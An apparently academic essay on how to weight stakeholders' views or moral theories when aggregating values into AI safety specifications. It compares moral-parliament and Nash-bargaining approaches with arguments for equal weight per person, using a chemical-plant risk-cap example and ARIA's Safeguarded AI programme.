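# Credence-Weighted Seats and Equal Weight for Persons in Aggregating Values for AI

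## Specifications, stakeholders and moral parliaments

A safety specification formally states the requirements an AI system's behaviour must meet. For example, it might cap the yearly probability that an automated chemical plant leaks, or bar a DNA synthesis machine from making dangerous sequences. People affected by such a system often want different specifications, but a plant can run under only one cap at a time. Whoever sets the cap must combine several views into a single number, and every method of doing that gives each view some amount of influence, called its weight.

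Weights for aggregating values come from two traditions. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how a person should act while unsure which moral theory is true. One of their models, the moral parliament, gives each theory delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1). Elections and public consultations deal instead with stakeholders, the people or groups whose interests or views are to count, and usually give each person the same influence. Either kind of weight can go into the same mathematical rule for reaching a compromise, so the calculation would not reveal the mistake if a developer used one kind where the argument supports only the other.

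### What the proof covers

The need for one explicit specification is greatest in designs meant to provide a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) builds such designs from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the strongest case, the certificate is a proof that the system never violates the specification. If such a proof isn't feasible, the verifier may put an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or produce an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

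In their DNA synthesis example, an AI system would verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Suppose a vaccine laboratory wants a loose bound, because a tight one blocks harmless orders, while a public-health agency wants the tight one. The verifier can certify compliance with either bound, with equally sound proofs.

The guarantee can be adjusted for doubts about the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe over n steps will then stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% if ε is one in a thousand and n is 100. This adjustment does not cover the possibility that the specification expresses the wishes of the wrong people. A system could meet such a specification perfectly and still be the wrong system to build. The *Singapore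 Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, adopts the engineering distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?").

The 2024 framework's definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. A written specification also gives outsiders something definite to dispute, which they lack when a developer tunes a system in private. But people sometimes still disagree after deliberating, and the definition includes no method for turning their remaining views into a number.

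Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of specifications in place of one, or a probability distribution over several, but neither option avoids choosing how much weight each party gets. If the plant must satisfy every cap in a set, the tightest cap binds, so the most cautious party gets its way. A distribution needs a probability for each specification, and picking the probabilities means picking weights. They suggest distributions because adequate specifications are hard to write, so the probabilities most naturally express doubt about which specification is right rather than how many people favour each one.

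### What ARIA asked for, and what it got

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took up this kind of design in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences for up to 18 months. One open problem it listed was finding "quantitative bargaining solutions", or other rules for collective choice, for cases where stakeholders differ irreconcilably over what they want and how much risk they will accept. The call lists tools for deliberation separately, so the request for bargaining solutions seems to concern disagreement that remains after discussion. For background, ARIA pointed applicants to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), in which Conitzer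 and colleagues argue that when human feedback conflicts, developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA lists Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, among the six teams it funded. The team set out to elicit the risk thresholds and safety conditions that stakeholders find acceptable, and to combine them into specifications for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that limits the risks from other AI agents.

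An example in Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) shows how quickly stakeholders' demands can become irreconcilable. A hypothetical developer has two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests; for the permissive version, the figures are 0.9% and 3%. A safety team will tolerate at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one and the rest to the permissive one does, with 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows no more than about 58%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

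Teh and Goldberg respond by measuring how far a mixture falls short of each stakeholder's limit and minimising an average of the shortfalls. The basic version counts every stakeholder once, and Teh and Goldberg extend their main results to stakeholders with different weights. But counting each stakeholder once is not the same as counting each person once, because the customer in the example may be a single firm and the regulator may act for millions of people.

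A companion strand of the work does count persons. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which swapping the names of two voters does not change the result, and no voter's power depends on how plausible others find the reasons for the vote. A minority's power to block an option grows with its size. Under one of the paper's rules, a tenth of the voters can exclude an option if they all disapprove of it and all rank more than nine tenths of the options above it.

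In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) hold that the weights of stakeholder groups may need to change from one stage of AI development to the next, and that people should decide these changes democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. This is reasonable, but the council will also need a voting rule, and hence weights, so someone must eventually justify a set of weights by something other than the fact that a vote produced them.

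ARIA has meanwhile changed the programme around this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. Paying a dedicated team to develop machine-learning capabilities for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile, since many of those capabilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment) and turned to computer security. According to the current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is backing eight projects in that area with £22 million.

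In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, still seeks quantitative bargaining solutions for combining stakeholders' preferences, and now mentions cases where information about those preferences is partial or uncertain. Security is an easy test for such methods because hardly anyone affected by a firewall wants it to have exploitable bugs, so there is little to bargain over. The harder cases come when the same tools are used for power grids, medical devices and industrial process control, which Ammann lists as possible later applications.

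### Bargaining problems

Economists would describe many of these cases as bargaining problems. Two or more parties can have any one of a set of options if they agree on it. Each party's utility for an option is a number that measures how good the option is for that party. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A party's gain from an option is its utility for that option minus its utility at the disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule for picking an option based on this information.

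For an AI system, the disagreement point is often the system already in use. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study approval processes in which each stakeholder has a minimum standard and can only accept or reject a proposal. They note that stakeholders commonly judge a proposal against a reference point, such as the system in production, a previously approved policy or a conservative baseline. On that reading, a stakeholder who accepts a proposal is saying that their gain over the reference point is not negative.

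The choice of reference point is far from neutral, because a party that is comfortable with the present arrangement loses little by refusing to agree and can hold out for more. Keeping the present arrangement is also a decision, since the current system is one of the alternatives, as Teh and Goldberg observe of their chatbot developer.

Choo and colleagues look for any outcome that everyone accepts, or for proof that none exists. Sometimes there is none. For example, if two stakeholders prefer different options and each insists that its favourite get at least 60% of the traffic, no split satisfies both. Where many outcomes are acceptable, finding any one of them solves their problem. A bargaining solution must also choose among the acceptable outcomes, and it uses the weights to do so, giving a party with more weight an outcome closer to the one it prefers.

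A weight of 0.7 may mean that someone finds a moral theory 70% likely to be true, or that 70% of the people affected belong to a certain group. If the options, the utilities and the disagreement point are the same, the rule returns the same option in both cases, because it uses only the numbers. Which kind of weight should the rule use to choose a specification, and how much does the specification change when one kind replaces the other?

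### The risk-cap example

An invented example allows a numerical answer. A chemical plant is about to replace manual control with an AI controller, whose specification will cap the yearly probability of a leak. The cap, x, is measured on a scale from 0, the lowest leak probability the plant can achieve, to 1, the legal maximum. If the lowest achievable probability were 1 in 100,000 and the legal maximum 1 in 1,000, x = 0.5 would mean a cap of about 1 in 2,000.

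Two groups bargain over the cap x. Residents live near the plant and want the cap low. Their utility is 1 − x, so it falls at a constant rate as the cap rises towards the legal maximum. Customers buy what the plant makes and want the cap high, because a looser cap makes production cheaper. Their utility is √x, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the first loosening of the cap saves the most money.

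| Cap x | Residents' utility, 1 − x | Customers' utility, √x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the groups do not agree, the present manual control stays in place. Both groups give this outcome a utility of 0, so it is as bad for residents as the loosest legal cap and as bad for customers as the tightest achievable cap. Throughout the example, a group's gain from a cap therefore equals the group's utility from that cap, and both groups gain from every cap strictly between 0 and 1.

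A test of acceptability cannot settle the choice of x, because both groups would accept any cap on the scale over manual control. Looking for waste does not help either, because any change in x that helps one group hurts the other. The verifier could certify a controller that met the cap at x = 0.04 or x = 0.81, but it provides no basis for choosing between those values.

The disagreement point affects the bargaining range even in this simple case. If residents trusted the plant's human operators and scored manual control at 0.3, they would refuse any cap above 0.7. The range would shrink from the customers' end, even though neither group had changed its view of any cap.

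Although both utilities run from 0 to 1, half a unit may not mean as much to a resident as to a customer. Teh and Goldberg face the same problem with their chatbot, where a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points in harmful replies need not be as serious as the same shortfall in refusals. Only some bargaining solutions require such comparisons between parties.

The same curves can also describe a disagreement within one person. Suppose a safety official is torn between two moral theories. On the first, imposing risk on bystanders is bad in proportion to the risk; on the second, the benefits of production are good, with diminishing returns. The theories' scores for a cap could again be 1 − x and √x, and an official with credence 0.7 in the first theory would give it a weight of 0.7. For residents and customers, a weight of 0.7 on the residents' side needs another basis, perhaps that seven in ten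 of the people affected live near the plant. If a good argument then persuades the official that the first theory is probably false, that theory's weight should fall, but a weight based on the number of residents should stay the same because that number hasn't changed.

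## Credence as a weight on moral theories

The safety official has credence 0.7 in the theory about imposing risk (the risk theory) and 0.3 in the one about production (the production theory), but must still choose one cap. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a moral parliament for such cases. The theories' delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which says the best act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. This person would live mostly for themselves but might donate to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to secure the donation. Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor and did not think it exactly correct.

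A theory's share of the seats in this parliament represents one person's confidence that the theory is true. The theories are incompatible, so more confidence in one means less in the others. A theory can lose its seats without anyone being wronged, which might not be the case if the delegates represented people.

### How the parliament decides

Newberry and Ord (2021) turned the sketch into a procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They compare it with the simplest alternative, following whichever theory one finds most probable. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism and gives 10% to egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version then has 9%, less than egoism's 10%, so under this rule the person must follow egoism, which they think is probably false. In a parliament of 100 delegates, utilitarians have 90 however many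 versions they are divided among.

The delegates first negotiate. They can trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting. Under plurality voting, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates would win every motion and have no reason to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, even ten votes carry a 10% chance of winning, so the majority can gain by offering those ten delegates a deal.

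However, the lottery will sometimes pick an option that nearly every delegate finds appalling. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord keep a device from Bostrom's sketch in which the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would eventually notice the trick, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do.

In the worked example, Kira is choosing between three dishes for dinner. She divides her credence among four theories, which gives them 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates.

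| Theory | Delegates | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only people's welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, clams hardly at all | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and the Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine, but none strongly oppose the curry.

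They accept that the case is too loosely specified for a formal verdict. Without any deals, the curry gets at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork, against 40 for the pie. It would win if the Vertebrate Welfare delegates switched to it. They would give up little, since the only difference they see between linguine and curry is how much Kira enjoys her meal. But the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them in return on the dinner vote, and would have to promise votes on some other motion. The compromise therefore depends on the parliament having other motions to vote on, which the case does not specify.

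### Credences as exponents

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, dropped the voting and kept the bargaining. Their players are moral theories, and a player's utility for an option is its choiceworthiness, meaning how good the option is according to that theory. They use the weighted Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which picks the option that maximises

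(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to theory i, dᵢ is the theory's score for the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the person's credence in the theory. If both disagreement scores are 0, the official's product is (1 − x)^0.7 × (√x)^0.3, which is largest when the cap x is about 0.18.

This rule has clone independence, which means that splitting a theory into identical copies and dividing its credence among them leaves the outcome unchanged. This holds because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If the official lists the risk theory twice, with credence 0.35 each time, the two factors still multiply to (1 − x)^0.7 and the cap stays at 0.18. If the official instead ignored credences and gave every listed theory an exponent of 1, the cap would be 0.33 with the two theories listed once each, but 0.20 with the risk theory listed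 twice, even though the official's moral views had not changed.

Clone independence matters here because theories, unlike people, have no natural unit of counting. Utilitarians disagree about what happiness is and whether to judge acts or rules, and there is no fact about whether their views make up one theory or ten. A rule that depended on the number of theories would let whoever wrote the list influence the result. But the protection holds only while the total credence stays fixed. If seeing ten versions of utilitarianism written out makes the official more confident in utilitarianism as a whole, the cap will move.

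The disagreement point is harder to interpret for theories than for people, because there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including each theory's worst available score, doing nothing, and a lottery that picks one theory to follow, with each theory's chance equal to its credence. They would choose among these by checking which gives sensible results.

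### Stakes and fanaticism

The main rival to the parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means multiplying each theory's score for an option by one's credence in the theory, adding the results, and picking the option with the highest total. The method follows the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts, and it gives a theory more influence the larger its scores are.

Suppose the official has credence of only 0.01 in the risk theory and 0.99 in the production theory. Expected choiceworthiness is then 0.99√x + 0.01(1 − x), which is highest at the loosest legal cap, x = 1. If the official instead gives the same 0.01 credence to a theory on which the risk is a thousand times as bad, the best cap drops to about 0.002, close to the tightest the plant can achieve. Under the weighted Nash solution, the best cap is 0.98 in both cases, because multiplying a theory's scores by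 a thousand multiplies the product by the same constant for every cap.

Philosophers call it fanaticism when an improbable theory determines a decision because it implies enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. She multiplies her tiny credence in insect sentience by that number and devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering. In a moral parliament, these stakes would not give the insects' delegates any extra seats, because credence alone determines the number of seats. Delegates can still focus their bargaining on the decisions that matter most under their theory, but they give up influence over other decisions in exchange.

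Bargaining does not remove fanaticism completely. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores option A at 1,001, option B at 1,000 and disagreement at 0, while a theory with 1% credence scores them at 1, 2 and 0. Moving from A to B reduces the probable theory's gain over disagreement by about a thousandth and doubles the improbable theory's gain, so the Nash solution is B. If the probable theory instead scored disagreement at 999.9, the solution would be A. A theory can therefore benefit from where the disagreement point is set, although multiplying all its scores by the same positive number would not change the solution.

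Some also dispute whether fanaticism is a fault. An official who thinks that even a 1% chance of doing something monstrous calls for great caution would object that the Nash solution ignores the thousandfold difference. Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, any approach must be reckless about tiny probabilities of huge payoffs, excessively timid about them, or intransitive. The parliament can be intransitive. If three equally probable theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

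### Objections to bargaining between theories

Expected choiceworthiness requires comparing the stakes across theories, such as the wrongness of breaking an absolute prohibition against a given loss of happiness, and many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. The Nash solution avoids the problem because rescaling any theory's scores does not change the outcome. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply by normalising the scores first, for instance by giving every theory's scores the same variance across the options. Normalising also prevents inflated scores from giving a theory more influence, so this version is a more serious competitor to the Nash solution than the unnormalised one.

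Newberry and Ord object that adding up scores makes it hard to reach a compromise. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. However credence is divided between the theories, A or B has an expected score of at least 5.5, so C never wins. With equal credences and disagreement scores of 0, the Nash product is 5 for C and about 3.2 for both A and B, so C wins.

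But if a coin toss between A and B is available, each theory gives it an expected score of 5.5, and it also beats C on the Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against their own proposal. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give a fixed sum to a poverty charity or an animal charity. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its favoured charity gets, and disagreement gives each theory its worst possible score, the Nash solution divides the money according to James's credences. But giving everything to one charity, chosen at random with probabilities equal to his credences, would satisfy the rule equally well. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the gamble, so the rule does not capture what attracts those people to splitting.

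A more damaging objection is that the answer depends on how one bundles decisions. For example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to work on extinction risk or to homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
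| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both choices at once, and failure to agree gives the worst score on each theory, Jenny lets two die and funds the extinction-risk work, so each theory determines the choice it ranks as more important. If they bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time. The expected score on both theories is 0 instead of 9, and there is a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and supports the homeless, which both theories rank near the bottom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over one's whole life at once would avoid it, but nobody can do that, and they regard any smaller bundle as arbitrary. Newberry and Ord find the same dilemma in the parliament.

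Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), reply that the bundle should contain every plan the person is capable of deciding on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. This rule is reasonable, and it implies that someone drafting a safety specification who can settle the leak cap and the other clauses together should bargain over them as a package. Decisions that come up only later remain outside the bundle, so the rule reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that normalised expected choiceworthiness also has a small-worlds problem.

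In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of small worlds and the treatment of gambles. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave open whether bargaining or normalised expected choiceworthiness is better. The later conclusion seems right if both approaches have trouble with small worlds. Neither conclusion is a reason to doubt credence as the weight, since expected choiceworthiness also uses credences as multipliers.

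### Dividing resources by credence

Some philosophers want credence to determine a theory's share of resources directly. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities for future generations. Lloyd finds it intuitive to split the money 60/40. Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely produces this kind of split. For example, if under each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other, the donor maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to global health.

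The Nash solution splits the money 60/40 if both theories' scores are linear in the money. Lloyd points out that this no longer holds when one theory has diminishing returns, and illustrates it with curves of the same shape as those in the risk-cap example. If the health theory's score rises with the square root of its share, and failure to agree gives each theory its worst outcome, the Nash solution gives health only 43%. Using a credence of 0.6 as an exponent therefore doesn't guarantee a theory 60% of the money or of anything else.

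Kaczmarek and colleagues use credence to set the disagreement point, which produces the proportional split. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory and may spend it freely. Representatives make a deal only if both gain by it; otherwise, the proportional split stands. In one of their cases, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. Acting separately, one representative would fund a fertility programme and the other would fund contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both see some good in malaria nets, so they agree to spend everything on those.

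A leak cap cannot be divided like money. For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the outcome equals the credence in its theory, and letting the representatives bargain before the draw. If no deal removes the element of chance, the person either obeys the lottery or takes the most probable option. The three co-authors disagree about whether to obey a lottery with a 10% chance of requiring someone to push an innocent man in front of a trolley. One finds randomising plausible and another wildly unattractive.

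For the official with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, bargaining from this lottery leads to a cap of about 0.19, very close to the 0.18 from exponents. But Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted Nash solution to divide the gains from a deal. They consider this choice unimportant for their purposes, but it makes their method lose clone independence. If the official lists the risk theory as two copies with credence 0.35 each, the lottery is the same but the product gains an extra factor, and the cap falls to about 0.15. Also using the credences as exponents would fix this, but each credence would then enter the calculation twice.

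### Credences that change with the context

All these proposals give a theory one credence for the whole decision. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets the credence vary from one action to another. Its example is FROBO, a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. FROBO can save only one of two rooms, one holding scarce insulin that could save many patients and the other holding one unconscious patient. Predicting how long the blockade will last takes more computing power than FROBO has, so Szabo and Modgil reduce a theory's credence wherever its verdict depends on such predictions.

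In one version, act utilitarianism (which judges each act by its consequences) has credence 0.6 and scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, has credence 0.4 and scores the rooms at 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room. All the scores except the 3 come from FROBO's weak calculations, while the 3 comes from a rule about saving lives. Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind each unreliable score by 0.1, then rescale so that the credences for each room sum to 1. The credences for the left room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, but those for the right room become 0.13 and 0.87. Expected choiceworthiness is then 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so FROBO chooses the right room.

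This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can violate the principle whenever context can adjust the credences freely. They don't see this as necessarily a fault, because they consider it a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. The comparison explains the arithmetic well, but it gives FROBO no reason to enter the room that both theories rank lower.

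If the credences were the same for both rooms, the reversal could not happen under expected choiceworthiness. A slow processor is a reason to distrust FROBO's estimate of what the insulin would achieve, but it is no evidence that utilitarianism is false. The scores should account for that uncertainty, for instance by averaging over how long the blockade might last.

Szabo and Modgil also take their starting credences from the proportion of people who endorse each theory. If credences are read that way, lowering a theory's weight because the robot calculates slowly also lowers the influence of everyone who holds the theory, and doubts about the robot's forecasts do not justify that.

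## Equal weight as a claim of persons

A leak would harm the people who live near the plant whether or not their moral views are correct, so their influence on the cap needs a basis other than credence in a theory. Most arguments for equal weight start from something true of every affected person, such as moral worth, and try to derive an equal share of influence from it.

### From equal worth to an equal say

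The simplest argument for equal weight has three premises: all persons have equal moral worth; people of equal worth have a right to equal consideration of their interests; and when a group must choose one option for everyone, equal consideration means giving each person's view the same weight. In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl quote the political theorist Robert Dahl to support the step from the first premise to the second. They add that political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy.

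The third premise is the weak one, because an impartial official could consider everyone's interests equally without asking for anyone's view. As Li explains in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a society already shows its citizens equal respect when it distributes resources justly, and that this respect gives them no further claim to equal political power. He thought equal votes matter because people have come to see them as a symbol of equal standing. This reason would not apply in a society that attached no such meaning to them.

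Li replies that a symbol alone cannot justify a voting system. Convention is reason enough to wear black at a funeral, since another colour would show respect just as well. But votes decide laws that the state enforces, so citizens can ask why their votes count as they do, and "people feel that way" is not an adequate answer. Residents can ask the same about a leak cap, since they will live with whatever risk it permits. Still, a right to a justification is weaker than a right to equality, because a good enough reason for unequal weights would satisfy the first.

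A second argument adds the premise that residents and customers may still disagree about the cap after hearing each other out, and that anyone who ranks their judgements takes a side. Giving one person's judgement less weight then lets others overrule that person about their own interests without neutral grounds. Fairness between people who disagree would therefore require equal weights. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, quoted in *Having enough of a say* (Bengtson and Nielsen 2025), argues that people shut out of public debate may infer that others give them a lower moral standing, and concludes that justice demands "equal respect for the judgment of each".

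This argument is better, but Christiano's evidence comes from cases of exclusion, and a party with a weight of 0.3 is not excluded. The argument is also weaker where neutral ground exists, such as on a factual question that a test could settle.

### Unequal votes and unequal relations

The relational egalitarian philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny defend equal votes on the ground that people should relate as social equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. As Ingham (2021) reconstructs their argument in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, unequal political power is part of what makes some people superior to others, so everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. The argument applies even to a benevolent elite that always chooses well, since its members would still rank above everyone else.

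Kolodny measures influence by a person's chance of being decisive when every pattern of votes by the others is equally likely. Suppose three people decide by majority. Each is decisive only when the other two split, which happens in half of the possible patterns, so each person's influence is 1/2. If one of them had three votes and the others had one each, that person's influence would be 1 and the others would have none.

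Representative democracy is an obvious problem for this argument, because elected officials have far more influence than other citizens. Kolodny answers that citizens delegate their power to officials, much as a client does to a lawyer without becoming the lawyer's inferior. Ingham finds this unconvincing, partly because people who voted against an official have delegated nothing to that official.

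Two of Ingham's cases suggest that equal power is the wrong demand. In the first, racist thugs let a man vote but beat him up afterwards. His ballot counts as much as anyone's, so he has formally equal power, but he is hardly a social equal. In the second, a workers' cooperative appoints one member as manager. She alone assigns the jobs, but she must follow published criteria and will lose her membership if she departs from them. She has more power than her colleagues, but they have no reason to flatter her, because everyone knows her likes and dislikes will not affect the result.

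Ingham concludes that social equality requires equal arbitrary power, meaning power that people can use as they prefer. When someone has more of this power, others have an incentive to court them, and general awareness of that incentive is part of what gives that person higher status.

This distinction is useful for setting weights. A stakeholder may report a preferred cap for any reason, so a larger weight gives that stakeholder more arbitrary power. An analyst who feeds the reports into a published rule has no arbitrary power if others can check the calculation. Whoever chooses the weights has arbitrary power unless criteria constrain that choice.

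Ingham adds that unequal power affects status only if people know about it and it lasts long enough for them to respond. The relational argument against unequal weights is therefore strong for a permanent board that resets the plant's cap every year, but much weaker for a single anonymous survey, where nobody has time to try to win favour with the people whose answers count double.

Andreas Bengtson rejects the relational argument more broadly. In *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* (2020), he argues that people can relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals under unequal voting weights, and that relational equality sometimes makes unequal weights more just. Past exclusion might create such a case. Bengtson and Nielsen suggest that members of a minority that has just gained the vote after decades without it might be owed more than an equal say as compensation.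 Ingham's account is compatible with part of this, since he treats arbitrary power as one source of status among several. If customers are much richer than residents, extra weight for residents could make the two groups' overall standing more equal. But this defence supports only unequal weights that offset other inequalities, so it would not justify extra weight for a party that already has the advantage.

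### Enough of a say

Bengtson and Nielsen argue that people need enough of a say and that equality matters only as a means to that. They still support "one person, one vote" because votes are a positional good, meaning their value to you depends on how many others have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but a subordinate if everyone else has two. When two people decide by majority how to divide a cake, it makes little difference whether the weaker one holds 49% of the votes or 1%, so in such cases an unequal say is also insufficient.

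They test this on a democracy of five million voters in which one random person gets a second vote. Either the extra vote is too small to matter, in which case it violates neither equality nor sufficiency, or it makes a real difference to people's power, in which case everyone else has less than an equal say and less than a sufficient one. So if equality justifies giving each person one vote, sufficiency does too.

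Bengtson and Nielsen prefer sufficiency because a society where nobody has a vote satisfies equality perfectly. An egalitarian can reply that people should have a say and also have it equally, but they think the claim that people should have a say already brings in sufficiency. They also compare a society where one person has two votes and everyone else has one with a society where one person has one vote and everyone else has two. The second seems worse, and they suggest that this is because the person with one vote clearly lacks enough of a say.

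Bengtson and Nielsen's case for equal votes relies on the winner taking all, and bargaining rules do not work that way. In the risk-cap example, residents could set the cap at 0 with either 51% or 99% of the votes. Under the weighted Nash solution, a weight of 0.49 for customers gives a cap of about 0.32, while a weight of 0.01 gives about 0.005. The party with the smaller weight still affects the outcome, so it might have enough of a say without having an equal one. Sufficiency therefore permits more inequality in a bargaining rule than in an election, but a developer cannot determine how much more, because Bengtson and Nielsen set no threshold for what is enough.

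### What Harsanyi's theorem establishes

Economists often approach equal weights through a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.
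2. The overall ranking of prospects, by how good they are all things considered, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves this using an example with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. An apple has utility *a* for Ann, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. On that scale, let *w* be the value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* the value of a coconut for Ann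 and a banana for Bob.

One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and gives them both coconuts on tails. A second toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so the tosses are equally good by the Pareto principle. If x is the overall value of the apple and strawberry together, the first toss is worth x/2 and the second is worth (aw + sv)/2. Hence x = aw + sv, a weighted sum in which w is Ann's weight and v is Bob's.

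The proof derives the weights from the overall ranking and barely restricts them. Someone who thinks it nearly perfect for Ann to get the banana and Bob the coconut might set w at 0.99 and v at 0.01 and still satisfy every premise. This form of the Pareto principle does rule out a weight of zero, because if Bob's weight were zero, an improvement for him alone would not make the outcome better overall. Harsanyi's 1955 version used a weaker principle that allowed zero or even negative weights.

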